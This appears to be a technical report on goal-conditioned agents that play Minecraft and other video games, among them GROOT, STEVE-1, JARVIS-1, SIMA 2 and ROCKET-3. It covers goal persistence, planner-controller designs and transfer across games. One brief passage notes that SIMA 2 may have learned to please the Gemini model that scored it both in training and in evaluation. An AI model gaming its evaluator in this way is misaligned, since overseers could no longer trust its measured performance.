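### GROOT's goal codes

STEVE-1's goals show how a stretch of play ends, but not the steps that lead to that ending. A picture of a finished house, for example, contains little information about how to build it. *GROOT* instead takes a reference video of someone doing the task and learns how to summarise the video as a goal.

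A player's actions are easier to predict given the player's aim, and GROOT uses this to learn its goal codes. It has one network that watches a whole clip and produces a code g, and another that predicts each action from the frames so far and g. The two train together to minimise

−log π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, g) + β KL(q(g | whole clip), p(g | frames so far)),

averaged over the clip, where β sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards codes that help to predict actions. On its own, it would allow the code to record every detail of the clip, which would be useless in a new world. The second term penalises information in the code that a similar network couldn't have guessed from the frames so far. Adding it doubled the seagrass that the agent collected and raised its wood by half, but made little difference to its use of a bow.

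Human judges compared videos of the agents on 30 tasks. GROOT's rating was 150 points above STEVE-1's, equivalent to winning about 70% of comparisons between them. Experienced players rated far above both. GROOT's advantage was largest in building and tool use, where the procedure matters, while STEVE-1 was better at crafting.

GROOT's team also tested both agents on mining diamonds. They showed GROOT two 6.4-second videos, the first of digging down from the surface and the second of mining horizontally. GROOT dug to the right depth, stayed there for thousands of steps and found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16%). STEVE-1, given the equivalent goals, soon drifted down to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world and never found any. If the two agents were equally good, there would be about a 5% chance that all four successes were GROOT's. Neither video showed any crafting, so GROOT's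 success rate isn't comparable with those of agents that had to make their own pickaxe.

The result shows that a policy can keep pursuing a goal for a long time if the goal describes an ongoing activity. But the team chose the two activities and the depth at which to switch between them, so GROOT wasn't planning how to get the diamond.

In another experiment, the team joined a video of tree chopping to one of hunting. GROOT's surroundings then determined which task it pursued, so it collected wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain. It did each only about 60% as well as when given that task's video alone.

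GROOT avoids the cost of labels, which its successor, *GROOT-2*, describes as prohibitive for high-quality instructions. But without labels, nothing in GROOT's training specifies what a video is supposed to mean. Its results depend heavily on which reference video people choose, and its team suspects that the learned codes don't always match what people intend.

### Pan-1: visual goals from 500,000 hours of video

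Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan-1, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes an image as its goal. Pantograph, a robotics company, wants to train robots in a similar way. One of its founders, Alex, wrote on Hacker News that the model trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT.

Pan-1 also uses hindsight relabelling, with a later frame of each video as the goal for the earlier part. STEVE-1 learned to copy the actions that came before an outcome. Pantograph's method also uses a value function, which estimates roughly

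V(s, g) = P(the player later reaches g, starting from s).

If the goal image shows a village wall with its gap filled in, a frame in which the player faces the gap holding a block should have a higher value than one in which the player is walking away. The model can learn this from video alone because estimating the value doesn't require knowing the player's actions. It can also learn which frame tends to come next when a player is heading for a given goal. It then learns which keys to press from a smaller set of recordings that include actions.

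Reaching the goal image serves as the reward, so nobody has to write one for each task. Alex contrasts this with Dreamer, which he says needs a hand-written reward function for every task. DreamerV3 does, but Dreamer 4 learned from recordings to predict when a player would complete a task.

Pantograph reports that Pan-1 can fight monsters, build structures and search for particular objects when given goals it was not specifically trained on. For some of the building goals, the agent starts out holding an axe or pickaxe, so it has to switch to another item first. This is a small test of whether it can find an intermediate step for itself.

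The company argues that a model's ability to reach goals is more general if it learns this during pretraining than if the ability is added afterwards, as it was in STEVE-1. If so, video can supply much of what the other agents in this report learned from reward. So far, there is better evidence for the range of Pan-1's abilities than for their reliability. Alex says the team designed test environments after training the model, looking for interesting things it could do, and that the model is much less consistent than the scripted characters in ordinary games.

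### Two meanings of being goal-directed

All three agents follow goals, in that someone else can change their target by changing an input. An agent that has a goal in a stronger sense would keep pursuing it after the input was removed, resist distractions, and choose its own subgoals. STEVE-1 does poorly by this standard, because it punches the wrong animal and usually needs someone to tell it to gather logs before it makes planks.

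One could object that being easy to redirect is itself a sign of goal-directed competence. A policy that can get dirt, seeds or wood on request must have learned how its actions lead to different outcomes, while a fixed routine can produce only one. A human builder who switches from a wall to a roof when asked is still acting purposefully.

An experiment on an agent without an instruction input gives this objection some support. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a small network that learned Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, by reinforcement learning. The researcher trained linear probes to predict which item the agent would gather or craft next. These probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes given only the agent's observation, which includes its inventory. This is close to the test proposed earlier for VPT, and it gave no sign of an internal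 goal. The agent might still represent goals in a form that linear probes can't detect.

The researcher then retrained copies of the agent, each on a single task such as killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. Different tasks used partly different weights, and an agent that received the weights for two tasks generally pursued both. The researcher found no single place in the network where one target could be swapped for another. The post concludes that the agent has a collection of reflexes for particular goals and no general-purpose long-range reasoning.

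This agent keeps its goals without instructions, but only because training built them into its behaviour. STEVE-1 depends on instructions but can apply the same skills to many goals. The ability to keep a goal therefore doesn't imply the ability to pursue many, or vice versa.

An agent can both follow a goal it was given and have goals of its own. Faldor and colleagues gave a team of Gemini agents a goal as an instruction, but left them to choose their own subgoals for 27 hours. The instruction stayed in place throughout, so the run doesn't show whether the agents would have continued without it.

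An instruction also does not guarantee that an agent will pursue its goal steadily. In a 141-hour Minecraft test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the agent spent several hours farming potatoes after an exploding monster killed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026). This might have been a lapse or a cautious way to rebuild its food supply, and knowing what the agent did with the potatoes would help show which.

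### A test: take away the tree or the instruction

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "get wood" and starts walking towards a tree. Researchers then remove the tree, the instruction or both, or give the agent a different instruction.

| Change | Agent acting from habit | Follower | Agent that has the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tree | Does whatever the new scene suggests | Looks for another tree | Looks for another tree |
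| Remove the instruction | Chops the tree | Returns to its uninstructed behaviour | Chops the tree |
| Remove both | Does whatever the new scene suggests | Returns to its uninstructed behaviour | Looks for another tree |
| Change the instruction to "get seeds" | Chops the tree | Collects seeds | May get the wood first |

A follower and an agent that has the goal behave alike when only the tree is removed, and the agent that has the goal behaves like one acting from habit when only the instruction is removed. Removing both separates all three, as long as the agent doesn't look for trees anyway. Someone who sees easy redirection as a sign of competence would care more about the first row, where a good follower finds another tree, and the last, where it switches promptly to seeds.

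Wood is a poor target for STEVE-1 because VPT chops trees without any instruction. Dirt would be better, since the instruction makes a much larger difference to how much the agent collects. Researchers could tell the agent to collect dirt, then delete the instruction and move the agent to bare rock, with soil some distance away.

They would also need two comparison groups in the same place, one that keeps the instruction and one that never had it. A simple score for how much of the goal survives is

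R = (removed − never) / (kept − never),

where each term is the average amount of dirt that a group collects after the move. If the groups collect 3, 1 and 41 blocks, then R = (3 − 1) / (41 − 1) = 0.05, so almost none of the effect of the instruction survives. A score near 1 would mean that the agent had kept the goal.

STEVE-1 suits this test because it trained without a goal 10% of the time, so an empty input would be familiar. But it adds the goal to each frame it processes, so its six-second memory would still contain traces of the old instruction. The count should therefore begin well after those frames have left its memory. R would then probably be close to 0, because the network has nowhere else to store the instruction. An agent that can write notes might score much higher by copying the instruction into them.

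### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to have run the whole test, but several have run parts of it. Chaining prompts swaps one instruction for another, and STEVE-1 responded as an instruction follower should. It collected dirt until the prompt changed, then immediately began building a tower, and its supply of dirt fell as it built.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more controlled swap, in a simulated robot that receives the direction to its goal as input. The robot reached the goal in 45.8% of trials with the correct direction, but in only 0.2% when the researchers reversed the direction and changed nothing else. It evidently used the direction it was given and had no separate record of the goal that could override it.

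The tree-removal test is harder to run on agents whose goals refer to something on the screen. *Attacca* (2026) points out that some ways of specifying a target work only when the target is visible, so they don't help an agent that is still searching for it. Its own Minecraft policy takes a goal image from a different world and learns to find a matching object in its surroundings. Such an agent would still have a well-defined target after the tree was removed. STEVE-1 interprets goals loosely, so it might pursue something similar instead.

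The experiment closest to removing the instruction comes from robotics. *DeRail* (2026) tested five models that control a robot arm from images and written instructions, and changed the instruction partway through a task. The later the change, the less often the robot completed the new task. One leading model, π₀.₅, succeeded in 90% of trials when the instruction changed at step 10, but in 34% when it changed at step 25. On a second set of tasks, its success rate fell from 23% for early changes to below 1% for late ones.

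The researchers also trained a model on the instruction "remain still", then switched to it in the middle of a task. The robot often kept moving, especially if its gripper was already close to an object.

The evidence suggests that such a robot continues out of habit rather than because it has adopted its original goal. The researchers cleared the model's memory of the first task at each change of instruction, so only the scene and the robot's position could have kept it on that task. Sometimes the robot moved towards a third task that nobody had mentioned. In the training demonstrations, a gripper close to an object nearly always went on to grasp it, so the models learned to do the same almost regardless of the instruction. Continuing a task after its instruction is removed is therefore weak evidence of having a goal, unless the researchers also change the scene.

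STEVE-1 may switch goals more readily than these robots because its goals changed every few seconds during training, while the standard robot demonstrations keep one instruction from start to finish. If so, how easily a policy switches goals depends more on its training data than on how firmly it holds a goal.

*DeRail*'s remedy resembles classifier-free guidance. It runs the model with the new instruction and with the instruction for each task that seems to be pulling the robot off course, then moves the action further in the direction of the difference:

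a_final = a_new + λ Σᵢ (a_new − aᵢ) / dᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the action the model would take for competing task i, and dᵢ is the distance between the gripper and the path that demonstrators usually took for that task. The correction is strongest when the robot is close to a familiar path. It raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% in the middle range of switching times on the second set of tasks, without further training. The model was therefore still somewhat sensitive to the new instruction, but habit had usually outweighed it.

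## Language-model planners with learned controllers

STEVE-1 can chop a tree or dig a hole on request, but someone has to make the requests in the right order. Several teams have given that job to a language model, which has learned from text what a player needs to get a diamond, while a trained policy controls the agent's actions. In these systems, the language model contributes most to keeping the agent working toward its goal over many minutes, and the policy largely determines how often each step succeeds. Reinforcement learning can also teach a policy to persist within a single step.

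### The planner and controller loop

A large language model often takes a second or more to write a sentence, which is too slow for playing Minecraft one action at a time. It therefore acts as a planner, picking a subgoal g every few seconds or minutes. A faster network, the controller, picks each action aₜ from π(aₜ | sₜ, g), where sₜ is what the agent currently observes. Voyager dealt with the language model's slowness by writing programs instead.

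Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, introduced DEPS, the first agent with a language-model planner to reach a diamond. (Their Wang is not the one who led Voyager.) Asked for a diamond, the planner wrote a list that starts with three logs, 12 planks, four sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, two cobblestones and a stone pickaxe. The list contains a mistake, since a stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones. The loop would deal with it as follows:

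1. The controller completes the first six steps. The agent now has three planks, two sticks, two cobblestones, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe.
2. It tries to craft the stone pickaxe and fails.
3. A program called the descriptor reads the game's data and writes a short report of the failed step and the agent's inventory.
4. The language model explains the failure: the recipe needs three cobblestones and the agent has two.
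5. The language model writes a new plan that starts from the current inventory. The agent should mine one more cobblestone, craft the stone pickaxe and go on to iron.
6. The controller starts on the new plan.

The same loop can help much later in the task. An iron pickaxe often wears out before the agent finds a diamond, and the planner can then send the agent back for more iron. Dreamer 4 used a fixed list of prompts, which didn't allow this. The controller doesn't need to keep track of the final goal, because the task stays in the planner's prompt.

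### DEPS and JARVIS-1

DEPS also chooses among subgoals that the agent could pursue in any order. A small network estimates the number of steps μ(g, s) that each subgoal g would take from the current situation s, and the agent picks a subgoal with probability proportional to exp(−μ(g, s)). In a savanna, for example, it would choose an acacia tree because no oaks grow there.

DEPS got a diamond in 0.59% of ten-minute games. The agent started with an axe, and its controller, trained by behavioural cloning, used a simplified set of 42 actions.

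The same group's next agent, *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), added a memory. It saves every plan that works, along with the task and the surroundings. For a new task, it works backwards to the items it will need, looks up plans for them, and prefers plans made in places that look similar. Before acting, it also checks each plan by predicting the inventory after every step, which should catch a missing item such as cobblestone. It usually needed two or three rounds of replanning, compared with more than six for DEPS.

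JARVIS-1 obtained a diamond in 9.2% of 30-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 6.2%. In 60-minute games, it obtained the pickaxe 12.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues compare the latter figure favourably with VPT's 2.5%, but JARVIS-1 played a much easier game. It faced no hostile monsters, played in constant daylight, and kept its items when it died. It also started with an iron axe and could craft or smelt with a single action, so its controller, STEVE-1, only had to gather materials.

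The planner's knowledge of Minecraft seems to have mattered more than its size. JARVIS-1 did about as well with ChatGPT as with GPT-4, but much worse with the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. A 13-billion-parameter version, trained further on text about Minecraft, performed about as well as ChatGPT.

### Instruct-to-Act: a controller that labels its own play

STEVE-1 learned to follow instructions from relabelled human play. In August 2026, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, presented Instruct-to-Act, whose controller learns from its own play instead. The controller is a version of DreamerV3 with 800 million parameters. It learns a world model and trains on milestone rewards, as the original did, and it learns to follow instructions at the same time:

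1. The controller plays without instructions, and the system stores its recent play.
2. The system picks out stretches of up to 20 steps, which together cover half of the stored play.
3. GPT-4o receives frames and actions from each stretch and writes a short instruction that would have led to it, such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe".
4. The controller trains to repeat its own actions when given that instruction.

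The full training loss is

L = L_Dreamer − λ Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, eₜ) + L_stop,

where L_Dreamer covers the world model, actor and critic, eₜ is an embedding of the instruction, and λ sets the weight of the cloning term. L_stop trains the controller to signal when it has finished an instruction. The cloning term can't teach the controller to do anything it has never done. If it has never smelted iron, no stretch of its play can receive that label. Reward therefore has to produce the skills, and cloning then attaches words to them.

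The planner and controller run in parallel during a game. The planner keeps brief notes and a draft plan, and sends a new instruction when the controller signals that it has finished or when the plan needs to change. The controller kept following the old instruction until a new one arrived, on average 51 steps after the signal. Running in parallel let the system process 37.5 game steps a second, compared with 13.4 when the game waited for the planner.

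Tang and colleagues tested the parts separately and together. In Minecraft, they used the MineRL diamond task, which has simplified actions and a 15-minute limit.

| Agent | Minecraft diamond task | Crafter | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 8.2 | 12.6 | 809 |
| GPT-4o choosing actions directly | 10.4 | 8.7 | 670 |
| GPT-4o and controller | 11.7 | 14.1 | 891 |

The Minecraft scores are average totals of milestone reward, so they don't show how often an agent found a diamond.

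GPT-4o beat the controller in Minecraft but lost to it in Crafter and Atari. This is likely because the simplified Minecraft interface reduces crafting to single actions, so knowing what to craft next helps a great deal. Atari games depend more on quick reactions.

The combination scored highest in all three columns, but its lead over GPT-4o alone in Minecraft may not be reliable, because GPT-4o with a controller scored only 10.0 in another of the team's Minecraft experiments. The combination's lead over the controller alone is larger and more convincing.

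Because the planner and controller communicate in ordinary language, the planner could be changed without retraining the controller. With the same controller, Gemma 3 scored 9.7 in Minecraft, LLaVA 9.9 and Qwen2.5-VL 11.1. The choice of model to write the training instructions also made little difference. Across nine pairings of instruction writer and planner, scores ranged from 9.2 to 10.2.

Whether the training instructions were meaningful mattered much more. The next table shows how the controller, trained on different kinds of instruction, performed with Qwen2.5-VL as the planner.

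| Source of training instructions | Minecraft score |
|---|---|
| The game's own data | 11.4 |
| Vision-language model | 11.1 |
| Fixed templates | 9.9 |
| Labels for clusters of similar actions | 8.9 |
| Random text | 8.3 |
| None | 8.2 |

When the controller was trained with random instructions, the system scored about the same as the controller alone, so even a good planner adds almost nothing if the controller hasn't learned what the planner's instructions mean.

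The controller followed 96% of instructions in Minecraft and an average of 92.8% across Minecraft, Atari and Pico Park, a cooperative puzzle game. One of the researchers judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and GPT-5.5's verdict matched in 93.2% of cases. The instructions were mostly easy, since 83% of those collected in Minecraft described a single immediate action. If failures were independent, an agent that needed 25 instructions to get a diamond would complete all of them on the first try only about 36% of the time at a 96% success rate. The planner can repeat a failed instruction, though, so one failure needn't end the attempt.

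### Planning and acting in one model

A single vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can also choose actions itself. Two recent projects used reinforcement learning to train such models, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Both tested on more than 800 short Minecraft tasks rather than on getting a diamond from scratch.

*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced CrossAgent, an agent that chooses at each step how detailed its action should be. It can give a broad command such as "move forward", name a target and its position on the screen, or specify exact mouse and key inputs. When hunting a sheep, it mostly uses broad commands to search, then switches to targets and exact inputs to attack.

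The model first learns all three kinds of action from annotated human play. It then trains on single steps, with a reward whenever its action translates into the one the human took. Finally, it trains on 30 complete tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and a small penalty for each token it writes. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need a critic.

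CrossAgent's average success rate was 54.6%, compared with 41.6% without the single-step stage. The full version succeeded 68.8% of the time on tasks it had practised and 49.1% of the time on tasks it had not.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made CrossAgent more reliable without widening the range of tasks it could do. CrossAgent completed 58.7% of the tasks at least once, slightly fewer than the 62.8% for OpenHA, an earlier agent that learned only by imitation. But OpenHA's average success rate was 31.5%, so it often failed at tasks it was able to do. The share of tasks completed at least once also depends on how many attempts each agent gets. Reward had a similar effect on VPT.

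Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, used a similar algorithm with ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. A complete game is too long for the model to process at once, so GROW splits each game into individual steps. If a game of H steps has final result R (1 for success, 0 for failure), step t receives

rₜ = γ^(H−t) R, with advantage Aₜ = (rₜ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group of games. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

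With a discount factor γ of 0.995, a step 128 actions before success receives 53% of the reward. With γ lowered to 0.9, that step receives almost none, and success on mining tasks fell from 59.6% to 42.0%.

After imitating human play, the model practised only eight tasks with reward.

| Tasks | Training | Mining | Crafting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Imitation only | 35.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
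| Practised | With reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Not practised | Imitation only | 41.9% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| Not practised | With reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 68.2% | 47.5% |

Over all tasks, the final success rates were 59.6% for mining, 68.4% for crafting and 49.0% for combat.

Wu and colleagues also tested two kinds of persistence. To break obsidian with an iron pickaxe, the agent must keep aiming at the same block for a long time. To kill a witch that starts out of sight, it must search for her and find her again if she moves away. The agent never succeeded at either task after imitation alone. After reinforcement learning, it broke the obsidian in 63.3% of attempts and killed the witch in 50.0%, although it had practised neither task. But it has no long-term memory, and the team considers it suited mainly to single-step tasks.

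### Which half supplies persistence and which supplies skill

The clearest evidence on skill comes from DEPS, whose success rate for diamonds rose from 0.59% to 60% with an ideal controller that could carry out any subgoal. The real controller collected a log in 39% of its attempts, three pieces of iron ore in 16%, and a diamond in 35% when it already had an iron pickaxe. If the agent had one independent attempt at each of these steps, and at mining cobblestone, smelting, and crafting the furnace and three pickaxes, it would succeed about 1% of the time. Weak control is therefore enough to explain most of DEPS's failures. The planner was also flawed, since 40% of attempts still failed with an ideal controller.

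Wang and colleagues also varied how often DEPS could replan, with the same controller throughout. On a group of tasks that mostly involved making iron tools, it succeeded 0.5% of the time with no replanning, 1.9% with up to five rounds and 13.8% with no fixed limit. The agent therefore succeeded much more often when it was given a new plan after a failure, though some of the improvement came from correcting bad plans, such as the one with too few cobblestones, and not from persistence alone.

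JARVIS-1 provides more direct evidence of persistence. Its success rate for the diamond pickaxe doubled when it had an hour instead of half an hour, while VPT's rose only from 2.5% to 3% with an hour instead of 20 minutes. When its pickaxe broke, JARVIS-1 made another from whatever it had, whereas VPT tended to mine with the wrong tools or craft things it didn't need. VPT had trained only on ten-minute games, which may explain part of the difference.

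Much of a planner's persistence comes from the ordinary program that runs the language model in a loop. When the program detects that a step has failed, it calls the model again with the original task still in the prompt. The model supplies the knowledge needed to work out what went wrong and what to do next.

GROW's results show that not all persistence has to come from a planner. The policy learned from reward to keep hitting a block and to look for a target it couldn't see, both of which take seconds rather than minutes. A planner could not easily supply this kind of persistence, because it would have to keep interrupting the controller.

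As controllers improve, more of the failures may come from planning. Tang and colleagues examined 100 failures in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two Instruct-to-Act agents work together. The planners had given both agents nearly the same job in 96 of them, and a controller had failed to follow its instructions in only three. An agent playing alone can't duplicate a partner's work, so the share of failures that come from planning may be different in the diamond task.

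## Agents trained for many games: do the Minecraft findings carry over?

Nearly all the agents described so far were trained and tested in Minecraft. Some newer agents train in one set of games and then play others, which helps show how much of a prior is specific to one game. Skill at seeing and moving in three dimensions carries over fairly well, whether learned from human play or from reward. Knowledge of how a particular game works carries over much less, unless the agent includes a language model that already has some knowledge of the game. Persistence is the hardest to judge, because few agents have been tested on long tasks in unfamiliar games.

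### Copying people across many games

Behavioural cloning extends easily to many games because most games use the same few control devices. Yue and colleagues trained their policies on over 8,300 hours of play from more than 40 games, including Minecraft. Human judges generally preferred the play of the larger policies. However, Yue and colleagues tested the policies on games from the training set, in runs of a minute or two. Their results show that one network can learn many games, but they don't show that practice in one game helps with another.

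Better evidence of that comes from Game-TARS, an agent trained on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports that adding data from other games raised the agent's success rate on short Minecraft tasks from 42% to 65%. Adding general image and text data, along with recordings of agents doing other computer work, raised it to 72%. The paper doesn't report the effect of adding an equal amount of Minecraft play instead, so some of the gain may come from the quantity of data rather than its variety.

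Game-TARS also played four web games it had not trained on, and in two of them it beat people who were new to the game. These were short tests of quick reactions, and the team paused the games while the model chose its actions.

Game-TARS's training also aimed to reduce causal confusion, in which a model learns to copy the previous action instead of responding to the game. Players repeat their previous action in more than 90% of steps. Game-TARS halves the weight of an action each time it repeats, so a long run of identical actions counts for less than two unrepeated actions. This reduced the model's overall accuracy at predicting players' actions from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy on changes of action from 12% to 39%. Its success rate in Minecraft combat rose from 15% to 22%.

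*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of what carries over. The team collected 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games in which players had chosen to show a picture of their gamepad on the screen. A network read the button presses from the picture with 96% accuracy, so the team didn't need to pay players or infer actions from their effects.

To test transfer, the team left one game out of the training data, then trained the finished model on a small amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and received the same play. With 30 hours of play from a three-dimensional action game, pretraining improved success rates by the following amounts:

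| Type of task | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

A 52% relative improvement would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. The figures are rough because they come from a single game, but the pattern is plausible, since many games require a player to dodge an attack or walk around a wall, while few share the same special rules. Similarity between games also seems to matter. Averaged across different amounts of data, pretraining helped by 25% in this game but only 10% in one viewed from above, a style less common in the training videos.

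The ability to infer players' actions from video can also carry over to a new game. In *D2E* (2025), an inverse dynamics model trained on several games identified key presses in Battlefield 6, a shooting game not in its training data, with 63% accuracy. A model trained specifically for that game did no better. Similarly, what Dreamer 4's world model learned about actions in one region of Minecraft carried over to other regions.

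### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

Google DeepMind's first SIMA agent, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of three-dimensional games, using the screen, keyboard and mouse. It understood only the vocabulary in its training data. The SIMA Team (2025) built the agent's successor, SIMA 2, on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model.

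SIMA 2 learned mostly from human play labelled with language. Some players described their own actions after a session. Others worked in pairs, with one person watching and giving instructions while the other played. In the paired recordings, the instructions caused the player's behaviour, whereas a label written afterwards may miss what the player was trying to do. A larger Gemini model then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of recordings.

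The agent then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. It practiced only in seven commercial games and three research environments, where it eventually succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and nearly as often as experienced players.

SIMA 2 was not trained on Minecraft. The team tested it there on 50 types of mining, crafting and combat task from MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tests, with 15 different starting conditions for each type. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, while the first SIMA could do only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

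That number makes SIMA 2 sound more reliable than it was. If one success in 15 attempts is enough to count, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time at every type of task would be expected to complete

50 × (1 − 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 27

of them. SIMA 2's average success rate was more than 10 percentage points above the first SIMA's, so the improvement was real, but it still failed often.

People who had played other video games but not Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places. People also learned the game within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

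Although SIMA 2 had not practised Minecraft, Gemini had probably learned a lot about it from text and images. ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game. SIMA 2 again beat its predecessor there by more than 10 percentage points. Beginners succeeded about 32% of the time on a sample of the ASKA tasks.

Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself: without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. The first SIMA had practised using the controls but lacked Gemini's knowledge. SIMA 2 probably did better because it had both, much as Dreamer 4 needed both good control and a task input to make iron pickaxes reliably. But SIMA 2 also had more varied training than the first SIMA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Gemini.

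Learning to play games weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. Its scores fell by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science, relative to the original model's. The team had mixed some of Gemini's ordinary training data with the gameplay to limit this kind of forgetting.

### Learning a new game without human players

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable from the current situation, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success, so nobody has to write a reward for each task. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts.

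In ASKA, the team first ran this process on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. However, the same model scored the agent both during training and in the final evaluation, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly.

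A second test is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. After practising tasks that Gemini chose, SIMA 2 got much further than before through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, and built a shelter within an hour. A person told it what to do at each stage, so the result shows that it had learned new skills, but not that it could plan the sequence.

The team also tested whether the improvement carried over to new places. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that creates explorable environments from text or images, and was then tested in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on most of the new tasks too. Nearly all the tasks involved finding something and going to it, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom in a landscape.

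### ROCKET-3: from Minecraft to a robot car

ROCKET-3 is a more direct test of whether reinforcement learning in Minecraft helps elsewhere. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a goal-conditioned policy learned from human play. The policy's goal is a picture taken from a different viewpoint, with the target object outlined. The agent often can't see the target at first, so it has to work out where to go from landmarks that appear in both views.

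The team generated about 100,000 tasks automatically:

1. A program picks a random place in a Minecraft world and adds blocks or animals.
2. It moves the player to another viewpoint and takes the goal picture.
3. It selects a visible object and outlines it.
4. It puts the agent at a new starting point, typically 20 to 60 blocks away, and gives a reward if the agent does what the task requires, such as breaking the block or shooting the animal.

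To find the object in the picture, the program calculates its position relative to the player's line of sight. If the object is C_z blocks ahead and C_x blocks to the right, its horizontal position in an image W pixels wide is

u = (W/2) × [1 + C_x / (C_z tan(f/2))],

where f is the horizontal field of view. With a 90-degree view, an object 10 blocks ahead and five to the right appears three-quarters of the way across the image. A separate model then traces its outline.

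Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 7% to 28%. Success in archery rose from less than 1% to 28%, so the policy had probably already learned something about archery from human players but rarely used it. Policies without pretraining failed, and the policy's performance eventually collapsed when the team removed the KL penalty. VPT's main findings therefore applied to a large set of short tasks as well as to one long one.

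The kind of goal may also matter. When the team gave STEVE-1 the same reinforcement learning but with written instructions as goals, its success rate stayed close to zero. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which don't help an agent find an object it can't see. But STEVE-1 is also a different network, which could explain some or all of the difference.

An agent trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks did better than one trained on hard tasks alone, even though it spent only a third of its practice on the hard ones. This fits the earlier evidence that agents need some successes to learn from.

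The team then tested ROCKET-3 in three other settings without further training, using simple rules to convert its Minecraft actions into each setting's controls. In DMLab, a set of three-dimensional research environments, it collected fruit. In a more realistic world built with Unreal Engine, it searched for injured people and carried them to stretchers. In the real world, it steered a small robot car towards a ball. Reinforcement learning in Minecraft improved its results in all three settings.

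In the harder version of the car task, a cardboard box hid the ball, so the car had to go round it. The policy succeeded in 3 of 12 trials before reinforcement learning and 8 of 12 afterwards. If the training had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur about 5% of the time. In three trials the car set off in the wrong direction but corrected itself and reached the ball, which is modest evidence of goal-directed recovery.

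ROCKET-3 seems to have learned a general skill of finding and approaching a marked object. Some of its ability to cope with new scenery came from an image network that was trained before the project and stayed fixed during it. The transfer had clear limits. When the ball was more than ten metres away down a white marble hallway, the car repeatedly stopped to spin in circles, although nothing blocked its path. It did better in a corridor with a textured carpet. In the Unreal world, the agent couldn't open doors.

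These tests provide little evidence about long-term planning. The Minecraft tasks lasted 30 seconds at most, and the best route for the car took only about 30 actions. ROCKET-3 never had to choose which of several objects to get first, or to make a tool it would need later.

### Missions that last for hours

Lumine has completed much longer tasks in unfamiliar games. ByteDance Seed (2025) trained this vision-language model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 1,731 hours of Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, then on 200 hours of play with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. Without training on any other game, Lumine completed a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours.

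| Agent | Training | Results outside the training games | Length of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues' policies | 8,300 hours, over 40 games | Not tested | One to two minutes |
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours, over 500 games | Beat beginners in two of four web games | Up to 600 steps in Minecraft |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | Learned a new game better from the same data | Usually a few minutes |
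| SIMA 2 | Human play and reward in ten environments | Completed 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task | Mostly short; up to an hour with a person giving instructions |
| ROCKET-3 | Human play and 100,000 generated tasks in Minecraft | Found marked objects in two virtual settings and the real world | Up to 30 seconds in Minecraft |
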